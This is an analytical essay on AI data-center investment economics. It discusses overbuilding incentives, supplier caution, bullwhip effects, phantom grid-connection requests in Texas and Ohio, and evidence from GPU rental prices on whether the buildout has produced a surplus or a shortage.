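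Business stealing can happen without leaving any machines idle. The seven firms in the example all cover their costs, so none has overbuilt, but together they have spent $70 billion entering a market that three firms could have served for $30 billion. They would overbuild if each firm also ordered compute for customers that several of them were counting on.

### Why some executives prefer to err high

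Some executives have said that they would rather build too much than too little. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. He argued that Google could use any extra infrastructure elsewhere in its business. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the larger risk.

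Both men were applying the rule for a single firm, which should order more when a shortage would cost it more than a surplus. Google and Meta can afford to follow that rule because they make large profits from advertising, so a bad guess about AI would hurt their shareholders without threatening the companies' survival. Amodei has to keep Anthropic's orders low enough for the company to survive slow growth. He said its spending was comparable to that of the biggest players but somewhat less than some of them, which is consistent with the greater risk it faces.

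Neither executive accounts for the loss that extra capacity would impose on rivals, and both assume their own firm will have a use for any surplus. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta could use spare compute in its main business or, at worst, slow new building until it needed the capacity it already had. Slowing down would work well if only Meta did it, but if every large buyer did so at once, spare chips would be worth little to anyone who needed to rent them out, and suppliers would lose much of their business.

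Executives who say this may want to sound committed because they are raising money or competing for researchers. Their spending is better evidence, and it has matched what they said.

### When large orders are justified

Very large potential profits can justify orders that would look reckless in an ordinary industry. Patel told Amodei that if AI amounted to a country of geniuses in a data center, he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. Amodei agreed that AI would earn trillions, probably before 2030, but he would not order on that scale because if the breakthrough came a year late, the firm would go bankrupt.

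A large prize can also make firms spend more in total than they needed to spend to win it. Suppose four firms are competing for a position worth $2 trillion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each firm does best by spending $375 billion if the others do the same. Its one-in-four chance of winning is then worth $500 billion on average, so it expects to gain $125 billion. Together the firms spend $1.5 trillion, and three of them win nothing. If they had all agreed to spend a tenth as much, each would have had the same chance of winning.

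Firms may also be right to build at the same time if each one's investment makes the others' more valuable. Large orders help chip makers pay for new factories, which can lower costs for every buyer. Once a company has redesigned its work around one AI product, other AI products are easier to sell to it. Economists call such effects complementarities, and where they are strong, a firm that built alone could lose money on an investment that would have been profitable if its rivals had built too. Gary and colleagues suggest that booms can have a collective benefit even when many investors lose money, because the knowledge and physical infrastructure remain.

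A surplus is possible under all of these explanations, so it would not by itself show which one was right. They differ more in what firms knew and did beforehand.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition neglect | Plans understate rivals' orders; capacity ordered when rents were highest earns the least | Plans already assumed that rivals would add capacity and prices would fall |
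| Preemption | Firms speed up after a rival's order or a new limit on sites, even as their own forecasts fall | Firms slow down when their own demand weakens, whatever rivals do |
| Learning by overshooting | High profits until capacity first exceeds demand; nobody could have estimated the limit earlier | Available data showed the limit in advance, as the number of hospitals did for EMI |
| Business stealing | A firm's new revenue mostly comes from rivals' customers | New capacity mostly serves new uses |
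| Complementarities | A firm's sales or costs improve after rivals build | Rivals' building only lowers prices and margins |

The shipping test will take the longest. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts show that compute rents were high in 2026, but much of the capacity ordered that year will open in 2027 or 2028, so a few years of returns will not be available until about 2030. Even then, the test would cover only one boom, whereas Greenwood and Hanson could study several.

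If a lawsuit or a prospectus made all the large firms' internal plans public, analysts could identify the cause of overbuilding sooner by adding up the market shares the firms assumed for the same year. If the shares came to 150%, at least some of the firms had counted on the same customers. If they came to about 100% and the market still proved too small, the firms had all overestimated total demand.

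OpenAI may be an early test of preemption. Its revenue was flat for two months in the autumn of 2026 while competitors kept building. If it now cuts its orders for sites and power, it is probably responding to its own demand. If it orders more without raising its revenue forecast, fear of losing its place becomes a better explanation, although it could also want the compute for research.

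## Why do chip makers and power companies build less than AI firms ask for?

AI firms want more hardware than their suppliers plan to make. Amodei guessed that the industry might build 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Dylan Patel forecast much less on the Dwarkesh Podcast, roughly 70 gigawatts in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. Suppliers plan to make less partly because they doubt their customers' forecasts, but even a supplier that fully believed them could have good reason to build less than its customers wanted.

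### A smaller prize from each gigawatt

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, earns far less from a gigawatt of compute than Nvidia or Anthropic does. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) from TSMC's 3-nanometer process. At roughly $20,000 each, a common trade estimate, those wafers bring TSMC about $1.1 billion, plus some revenue from packaging. Nvidia takes in about $35 billion per gigawatt, and Anthropic has earned revenue at a rate of up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt.

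If TSMC is a gigawatt short, its customers therefore lose far more than TSMC does. Suppose a supplier's plant costs half of what it earns when full. The supplier's critical ratio is then 0.5. With the forecast from the earlier example, the supplier should build one gigawatt, while the AI firm earning $50 million per megawatt would want 1.76 gigawatts.

A supplier without close rivals has even less reason to build, because customers it can't serve will usually wait. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. If three-quarters of a supplier's unserved customers come back later, a shortage costs it only a quarter as much. Its critical ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and its best plant size falls to 0.51 gigawatts.

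Suppliers also need demand to last longer than AI firms do. A lab that rents a megawatt for $12 million a year and earns $50 million from it covers the year's rent in about three months. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that factories able to make a gigawatt of chips every year cost about $6 billion. If their owners make a profit of $2 billion a year, they need three years of full orders to recover that cost, after two or three years of construction. Power plants last about 30 years, far longer than any chip they will power.

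AI firms could remove much of this risk by paying for the factories. Dylan Patel thinks that $10 billion would persuade Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors in ASML's machines, to expand much faster. But a lab would have to fund every company in the supply chain this way, and he doesn't expect that to happen in the next few years. He estimates the labs' 2027 revenue at hundreds of billions of dollars, compared with about $2 trillion of investment across the industry.

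### Earlier busts

Memory makers recently saw demand collapse. Micron, the largest American memory maker, earned $8.7 billion on revenue of $30.8 billion in its 2022 fiscal year. Customers then ran down the stocks they had built up during the pandemic. In fiscal 2023 Micron's revenue halved to $15.5 billion, and it lost $5.8 billion. It cut spending on plant and equipment by more than a third in the same fiscal year that ChatGPT was released. Some of the memory that AI firms lacked in 2026 would probably have existed if Micron and its competitors had kept building.

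Gas-turbine makers have been through two busts. American developers added about 237 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, much of it in the first few years. Calpine, one of the most aggressive builders, went bankrupt in 2005 owing about $22 billion. In November 2017, Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year, against demand for 110. A month later, General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business.

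These suppliers are expanding, but more slowly than AI firms' demand has grown. The table shows what three of them told investors in late 2025 and early 2026.

| Company | Demand it reported | Planned expansion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC | AI chip revenue growing by more than 50% a year through 2029 | Investment of $52–56 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion |
| Micron | Several key customers wanting 1.5 to 2 times what it could supply | Investment of $20 billion in fiscal 2026, up from $13.8 billion |
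| GE Vernova (gas turbines) | About 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations | Output of 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026 and 24 by 2028 |

GE Vernova would need four years to fill its orders at its 2026 pace, yet it planned to raise output by only a fifth. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless investment would be a disaster for the company.

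ASML has already overestimated demand once. In 2022 it planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but it sold 48 in 2025. Dylan Patel, whose account is secondhand, says that early in 2026 Zeiss did not expect to need to make mirrors for 100 machines a year. Zeiss has since accepted 100 as a target for the end of the decade, which Patel considers too low. Zeiss would have reason to hesitate if it had prepared to supply mirrors for 90 machines a year and then supplied about half that.

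### New power plants lower their own price

A company that builds a power plant also reduces what its other plants earn. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models an investor who allows for this while facing uncertain demand and slow, irreversible construction. In the model, the investor's best choice can be to stop building while demand for electricity is still growing.

Their assumptions about Texas show how large the effect can be. Demand starts at 63 gigawatts and the price at $30 per megawatt-hour. On their demand curves, another gigawatt of supply lowers the price by about 66 cents. A newcomer would take in about $29,300 an hour from that gigawatt. A company that already owned 20 gigawatts would take in the same amount but lose $13,300 an hour in revenue from its older plants, so its revenue would rise only 55% as much as the newcomer's.

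Newcomers don't have this problem, but they need turbines, and Crosier and colleagues put the wait for new ones at five to seven years. About 35% of the gas projects proposed to a Texas state fund have withdrawn, partly because of turbine shortages, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by roughly two gigawatts, but its July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply.

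Regulated utilities have almost the opposite incentive, because state regulators usually let them earn a return on what they invest and collect it from all their customers. American Electric Power (AEP), which operates in 11 states, raised its five-year investment plan by 30% to $100 billion in October 2026, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). A grid can therefore end up with too many power lines and too few power plants. If the data centers never arrive, households and other businesses may pay for some of the unneeded equipment.

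### How orders swell on the way to the factory

A supplier sees its customers' orders, which can rise and fall much more than final demand. Procter & Gamble noticed that distributors' orders for diapers varied widely, even though babies used them at a steady rate. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) calls this the bullwhip effect and identifies four causes: buyers updating their forecasts after each sale, buyers exaggerating orders during a shortage, orders placed in large batches, and changing prices.

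To show how forecasting alone can do it, they model a shop whose sales *D* partly carry over from one period to the next:

*D*ₜ = *d* + *ρD*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

Here *d* is a constant, *ρ* is the share that carries over and *u* is random. Goods arrive *v* periods after the shop orders them. Its best order, *z*, is

*z*ₜ = *D*ₜ₋₁ + [*ρ*(1 − *ρ*^(*v*+1)) / (1 − *ρ*)] × (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ₋₂)

The first term replaces what the shop just sold. The second adjusts its stock for the change in the sales it expects before delivery. Suppose 80% of any change in sales carries over to the next quarter and delivery takes four quarters. If sales rise from 100 to 110, the shop orders 137. If sales then slip to 108, it orders 103, so a 2% fall in sales cuts the supplier's orders by 25%. If delivery took eight quarters, the first order would be 145.

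The shop in this model can return unwanted goods for free. AI firms mostly can't, which should make them order more carefully. But their supply chain has many links (the lab, the cloud company, Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss), and each can add distortion.

Companies that sell equipment to chip factories have a further problem because their sales depend on how fast the factories' output is growing. Dylan Patel expects the world to install 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. Chip factories would then need to add 20 gigawatts of yearly output in 2027 and another 20 in 2028, so equipment makers would see flat AI orders even while installations kept growing. If installations then stayed at 70 gigawatts a year, the factories would need new machines for AI only for replacements and upgrades. Zeiss can therefore be right to worry about a slump even if AI firms keep buying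 record amounts of compute.

Human error can add to these swings. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, final version 1989), Sterman studied people playing the Beer Distribution Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own with the next player up the chain. Orders and beer both take weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

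Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks of the 36-week game, then eight a week until it ends. In the 11 games Sterman analyzed, orders peaked at an average of 15 cases for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories. An increase of four cases a week in customer purchases thus became an increase of 28 at the factory at the peak. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times what they would have been with a good ordering rule.

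The players gave beer they had already ordered only about a third of the weight they gave beer in stock. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

Lee and colleagues suggest that some of this behavior was reasonable, since players didn't know what customers would buy and had to learn from orders. But when Croson and Donohue told every player the odds of each level of demand and removed the other usual business causes, the swings remained (*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, 2006). Better information therefore helps but won't remove the whole effect. Wei seems to have wanted such information. He said he had asked cloud companies, his customers' customers, for evidence that AI was paying off.

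### Phantom orders

During a shortage, buyers may order more than they need. Suppose four AI firms each need 10 gigawatts of chips, and a supplier that can make only 30 gigawatts divides its output in proportion to orders. If each firm orders 10, each gets 7.5. If one firm orders 20, it gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If all four order 20, each gets 7.5 again, but the supplier now has orders for 80 gigawatts from firms that need 40.

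A supplier that built for all 80 would have half its plant idle. The surplus would also appear suddenly, because buyers would cancel their duplicate orders once they could get what they need. So the supplier has to discount what customers tell it. But if it assumes that half of every order is false, a firm that ordered honestly will get too little and learn to exaggerate. Building cautiously also keeps the queue long, which gives buyers more reason to place duplicate orders.

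Speculators make orders even harder to interpret. Dylan Patel describes people buying gas turbines to resell to data center developers. If a developer has also ordered a turbine from the manufacturer, one project appears twice in the order book.

Suppliers can protect themselves by charging for a place in the queue. GE Vernova takes non-refundable payments for its turbine reservations, so its 80 gigawatts are better evidence of demand than a list of free requests. Binding contracts also show that much AI demand is real. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, counted slightly under $1 trillion of non-cancelable data center leases signed by mid-October 2026.

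### The queue for the Texas grid

Data center developers have often been able to apply for grid connections very cheaply, and they don't know which utility will connect them first. According to RTO Insider, a developer may apply at several sites and withdraw the rest once one application succeeds. Duplicate applications are hard to detect when they go to different utilities or the developer plans to sell the project.

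The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests from large users for 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts a year later, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By spring 2026 the total was 410 gigawatts, 87% of it for data centers, according to 660 AM The Answer's *ERCOT reports highlight energy demands on state grid*.

Data centers alone accounted for about 357 gigawatts, far more than the 240–250 gigawatts of AI compute that Dylan Patel expects the whole world to install from 2026 through 2029. Some of the Texas projects would open after 2029 or do work other than AI, but most can't be built anywhere near as fast as their developers proposed.

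ERCOT's forecasts have been just as hard to believe. In April 2026 it projected that peak demand could reach 368 gigawatts in 2032, according to Bloomberg Government's *ERCOT Forecasts Unprecedented Power Demand Growth* (2026). The record for peak demand is 85.5 gigawatts. In September, Crosier and colleagues cited an ERCOT projection of 175 gigawatts for the same year, less than half the April figure. A power company that had built for the April figure would have staked a huge investment on applications that cost little to file.

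Power companies know that the queues of requests for electricity are overstated. James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, blamed speculation by developers, especially in Texas, according to *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026). Vistra has an interest in the matter because it profits when competitors build fewer plants. But demand would be large even if most requests were discounted. In the similar queue for new power plants, fewer than 20% of projects end up supplying electricity, according to RTO Insider. If 20% of the Texas requests were real, they would add 82 gigawatts, nearly doubling the state's record peak.

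False requests also delay real ones. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that ERCOT's review process was meant for 40 to 50 large projects, but 225 new requests arrived in 2025. Engineers can't easily decide what lines a data center needs when they don't know which other projects proposed nearby will be built.

A 2025 Texas law requires large applicants to pay a $100,000 screening fee and disclose duplicate requests within the state, according to Friedman's *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*. The fee may deter a speculator with no money, but it is only about 0.0002% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center.

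### What happened in Ohio when applicants had to pay

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in 2023 because it couldn't keep up with requests. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers were asking it for 30 gigawatts (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). All of its customers together have recently used 8 to 10.5 gigawatts at peak.

State regulators approved new terms in July 2025. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* lists them: a 12-year contract with minimum payments, an exit fee equal to three years of payments, and collateral from customers with weaker credit. Applicants had 45 days to ask for a study of their project or lose their place.

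| Stage | Data center demand | Share of the original 30 GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests before the new terms | 30 GW | 100% |
| Applicants that paid for a study | 13.0 GW at 36 sites | 43% |
| Contracts signed by February 2026 | 5.6 GW | 19% |

Demand did fall from 30 gigawatts to 13, as widely reported, but this happened before applicants had made large financial commitments. To stay in the queue, they had to pay only for the study, which the law firm Vorys estimated would cost $10,000 to $100,000. Many may have left because they had read the terms of the contract they would later have to sign. When applicants had to sign, 57% of the remaining demand dropped out.

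AEP's planners trusted the middle figure too much. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), filed that September, added 85% of the 13 gigawatts, or 11.1 gigawatts, to the company's long-term forecast, about twice what customers later signed for. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Federal Decision Raises New Questions About Data Center Forecasts, Utility Planning Assumptions* (2026) argued that unverified projections like these were raising electricity costs for everyone else.

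The 24 gigawatts that dropped out were not all phantom orders. A developer with a real customer might have refused a 12-year contract and moved to another state or generated its own power. Strict terms can therefore understate real demand, just as free applications overstate it. AEP Ohio had also signed 12.2 gigawatts of contracts before the new terms, bringing its total to 17.9 gigawatts, well above its existing peak.

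Demand in Ohio has since risen again. By October 2026, AEP's contracted large loads across all its states had grown 22% to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio. That project is nearly twice as large as everything customers had signed for under the new terms by February. AEP includes two kinds of agreement in its forecasts. It says one commits the customer to buy a minimum amount of electricity for several years, while the other covers only the cost of the connection.

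Other utilities are adopting similar rules. By March 2026, 51 sets of terms for large customers had been approved and another 26 were pending, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*.

### The scarcest input

A data center needs chips, memory, a building, cooling and power, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A firm with 10 gigawatts of chips, 8 of buildings and 6 of power can run only 6 gigawatts of chips. It has 4 gigawatts of idle chips and a power shortage at the same time. In November 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in.

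This firm has already paid for chips and buildings that it can't use without more power, so additional chips would add no revenue until the power arrived. Another gigawatt of power would add up to $50 billion a year in revenue, at $50 million per megawatt, and the electricity would cost about $0.6 billion a year.

Delays compound in a similar way. If five inputs each have an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, all five will arrive on time only 33% of the time. Guaranteeing one of them raises that to just 41%. For an 80% chance of opening on schedule, each input would need to be about 96% reliable. Real delays often share a cause, such as a lack of electricians, which makes the combined odds better than 33%. But a shared cause can also hold up many projects at once. In September, Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*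 that shortages of skilled labor and equipment were threatening even projects backed by the largest technology companies.

Suppliers therefore have to guess how much other suppliers will build. If TSMC expects there to be power for only 50 gigawatts of new chips, it has no good reason to make 70, and if power companies expect TSMC to make only 50, they have no reason to connect 70. Both could profit from building 70, but neither wants to do it unless the other does too.

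The scarcest input can also change while a firm waits for it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that data center capacity will grow by more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, and they warn that memory and processor chips may replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. A firm that spent 2026 securing sites and generators could then have too few chips to fill its buildings.

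## Has the AI buildout so far produced a surplus or a shortage?

So far the buildout has mostly produced a shortage. Rents for AI chips fell from 2023 to the autumn of 2025 and then rose for most of 2026. Some have fallen since October 2026, but they are still well above the cost of supplying the chips. A surplus could follow in 2027 or 2028, when much of the capacity that firms ordered during the shortage opens.

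### What rents can show

Chip rents are the best public evidence of a surplus or shortage, because outsiders can rarely see how many chips are idle. Even if they could, occupancy would be a poor guide, since a data center can be full and still lose money. It is more useful to compare the rent on a chip with the full cost of providing it, including the chip's purchase price.

The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, breaks even at a rent of about $2 an hour. One megawatt powers roughly 700 of them, so at a typical cost of $12 million per megawatt-year, each has to bring in $1.96 an hour around the clock. Electricity accounts for only about 10 cents of that. An owner who could get only $1.50 would never recover the purchase price but would still do better renting the chip out than switching it off.

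Rents can swing much more than the overall balance of supply and demand because most capacity never reaches the open market. Suppose owners and long-term tenants hold 90% of all chips. If they sublet chips equal to 3% of the total, the supply on the open market rises by 30%.

Rents also rise when supply shrinks. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that soaring memory prices led server makers to raise prices in early 2026 by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations. These delays and cancellations therefore caused part of that year's increase in rents.

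### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

Eugene Cheah, of the AI hosting company Featherless AI, recalled in an October 2024 essay that H100s had once rented for $8 an hour. By October 2025, a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. The difference of almost 80% overstates how far prices fell, because the $8 was a scarcity price for chips at short notice, and one-year contracts never cost anywhere near that much.

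The table shows two price series from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index combines prices from many cloud companies and marketplaces with a survey of contract prices. The one-year column gives the middle half of contract prices.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts | Midpoint of one-year contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
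| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

Rents on one-year contracts fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, or about 21% a year. A chip's rent normally falls as better chips appear, even without a surplus. If a new chip does three times the work of an H100 and rents for $6, a customer who can get either has no reason to pay more than $2 for the H100. An industry-wide surplus would also push down the rent on the new chip.

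There was probably a mild surplus of older chips in the autumn of 2025. Aging could explain most of the fall in the H100's rent, but $1.70 was below break-even, and SemiAnalysis recalls that cloud companies then had far more chips to rent and competed hard on price.

The price rise that followed is easier to interpret, because an aging chip should have kept getting cheaper. If the price of a one-year contract had kept falling at its earlier rate, it would have been about $1.54 in March 2026, but it was $2.35. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some owners were renewing contracts at the rates they had charged two or three years earlier.

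Nvidia told investors that by November customers were paying twice the original price to renew multi-year contracts on chips of the H100's generation, according to a machine-written summary of the call, DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in publicizing such renewals because buyers will pay more for chips that hold their value.

The H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on November 28, up 2.1% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200, which has the same processor and about 75% more memory, rented for $6.88. Large models need a lot of memory, so the H100's price may understate how scarce chips with more memory are.

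### Why published prices disagree

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite index fell 1% while one-year contract prices rose 38%. The index gives extra weight to the hyperscalers, which rarely change their posted prices. Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed and let the number of customers vary. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, so buyers could no longer tell from a posted price what it would cost to get one.

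Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals from neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure gives more weight to large rentals, and the two cover slightly different dates and sellers. Comparing the $1.70 contract price from 2025 with the $2.95 price from November 2026 would therefore overstate or understate the rise by an unknown amount.

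Contract length matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the price per megawatt-year at about $40 million for contracts of three to six months, more than $20 million for recent three-year contracts, and $9.7–18.7 million for five-year contracts. Part of the discount for longer contracts reflects aging, since a five-year tenant will be using an old chip by the end, and part probably reflects an expectation that the shortage will ease.

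Changes in these prices over time help to separate the effects of aging and scarcity. Between May and November 2026, the spot price of Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose by 28%, while the price of 12-month contracts rose by 22% and that of 24-month contracts by 14%, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If both contracts started at the same price, the second year of a two-year contract became only about 6% more expensive. Aging was as predictable in May as in November, so it is unlikely to explain the smaller increase for the second year. Buyers and sellers seem to expect most of the recent scarcity to be gone within about a year.

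### Microsoft's pause

In early 2025, many investors took Microsoft's retreat from some data center projects as a sign of a surplus. Drawing on conversations with people in the data center business, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported in February that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two landlords. They also said it had let preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt lapse. In March they estimated that Microsoft had abandoned two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months.

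Only the first of these figures refers to cancelled leases. Microsoft never confirmed the totals, but in April it said it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan in Ohio. It still planned to spend about $80 billion on data centers that fiscal year.

TD Cowen said that Microsoft gave up the two gigawatts mainly because it had decided not to support more of OpenAI's training, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel that November that he had not wanted to be stuck with one generation of chips for years. Neither explanation implies that Microsoft had idle machines.

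Microsoft was short of AI computing capacity in 2025. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, warned investors in April that capacity would be tight beyond June. In July she expected the shortage to last through December, and in October she expected it to last through at least June 2026. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 39% in the last quarter of 2025. Hood said growth would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the newly installed chips, some of which Microsoft had given to its own products and researchers.

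The pause can't have caused much of the shortage in 2025, because most of the abandoned projects would have opened after that year. It probably made Microsoft's shortage worse in 2026. In November 2025 Microsoft had chips it couldn't install for lack of buildings with power, which those projects would have supplied. The effect on the whole industry was smaller, since other companies took over some of the sites and OpenAI moved much of its business to other suppliers.

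Waiting may not have made compute more expensive for Microsoft. In November 2025 it signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with the neocloud IREN, which Cape Fear Advisors calculates at $9.7 million per megawatt-year. That is below the typical cost of compute and about half of what Nvidia later agreed to pay IREN. But Microsoft also lost sales while it waited, and the low rent doesn't recover them.

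Investors drew a similar conclusion in July 2026, when Meta's announcement that it would rent out some of its compute helped set off a sharp fall in AI shares. According to 龙's *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌*, the technology investor Gavin Baker argued that Meta had not cut its spending plans. Baker said chip rents had risen by 50–60% and described a start-up that had rented Nvidia chips for about $2 an hour and expected to pay nearly $4 to renew. The start-up is one anecdote from someone who invests in the industry, but the price indices also rose.

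### Falling rents in late 2026

The best evidence of a surplus dates from the last few weeks. In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs that prices were cooling more broadly, according to Parekh. SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. The rental price of the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, according to an index of completed rentals.

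Servers are also going unsold. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers they don't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. In the spring, customers with on-demand chips refused to give them up even as prices rose. Some of them may have been hoarding. If so, the shortage was less severe than it looked, and part of the overhang is those same chips returning to the market.

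These prices are still well above what a surplus would produce. One megawatt runs about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so if the chips are always in use, SpaceX's reduced rent comes to $42–50 million per megawatt-year, about four times the typical cost. The break-even rent at that cost is about $2.85 per chip-hour. Even if a megawatt-year cost $18.5 million, about what Nvidia is paying IREN, the break-even rent would be $4.40. The H200s at $5 would bring in about $31 million per megawatt-year.

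Weak demand is only one possible cause of the cuts. New American rules stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which should leave more chips for customers elsewhere. SpaceX rents out chips on short contracts and has good reason to find customers before Nvidia's next generation arrives in 2027. Anthropic, which has been short of compute, may be replacing old chips with better ones. And the H200's rental price rose by 14.7% in the week to November 28, just after SemiAnalysis's warning.

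### How much capacity is coming

About 60 gigawatts of data centers were under construction in October 2026, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. They expect more than 50 gigawatts to open in 2027, roughly as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner called an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and guessed about 25. SemiAnalysis replied with pictures of 40 campuses due to open in 2027, with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. Most of the campuses are more than half finished. Gerstner's estimate would be right only if almost every other site in the world, or many of these 40, missed that date.

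A finished building may still lack chips. In June, JPMorgan expected AI chip shipments to grow 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. That is down from 61% growth in 2026, though newer chips do more work and draw more power.

Local opposition has stopped some projects. MacCarthy cites the news site Heatmap, which counted $260 billion of cancellations in 2026. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, that is roughly five gigawatts, or more if the project values exclude chips.

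### The case for a glut and the case for a shortage

The two sides mostly measure different things over different periods, as the table shows.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Method | Commercial interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacCarthy, technology policy scholar | A glut after the present shortage | Comparison with railroads and internet networks | None obvious |
| Gartner, research firm | Revenue too low to repay planned spending through 2030 | Announced spending, financing and returns against forecast revenue | Sells advice to companies that buy technology |
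| Morgan Stanley, bank | Shortages in 2027 and 2028 | Forecast demand against new data center capacity | Earns fees from financing data centers |
| SemiAnalysis, research firm | Lasting shortage, with recent signs of cooling | Price surveys, transactions and tracking of construction sites | Sells data to investors and helps AI labs find chips |

Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030, but that AI will bring in $3.6 trillion at most (Cooter 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). Gartner also expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence. The consultancy Bain reached a similar conclusion, estimating that AI services would have to earn more than $6 trillion a year to pay for the infrastructure planned by 2031.

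Gartner's gap could exist even if every chip were busy, because customers might not pay enough to cover the full cost. But companies can cancel spending they have only announced. A building finished in 2029 will also earn money long after 2030, so the comparison overstates the problem if it counts the whole cost against the first few years of revenue. Revenue would have to be 2.4 times Gartner's forecast to close the gap. That would be a large forecast error, but *AI 2027*'s forecast of the leading company's revenue was too low by a factor of 1.7 after less than two years.

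Morgan Stanley expects demand for 56 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 and a supply of 51, according to MacCarthy. It expects an 18-gigawatt shortfall in 2028, which would disappear if demand came in 21% below forecast. Forecasts of AI demand have often missed by more than that.

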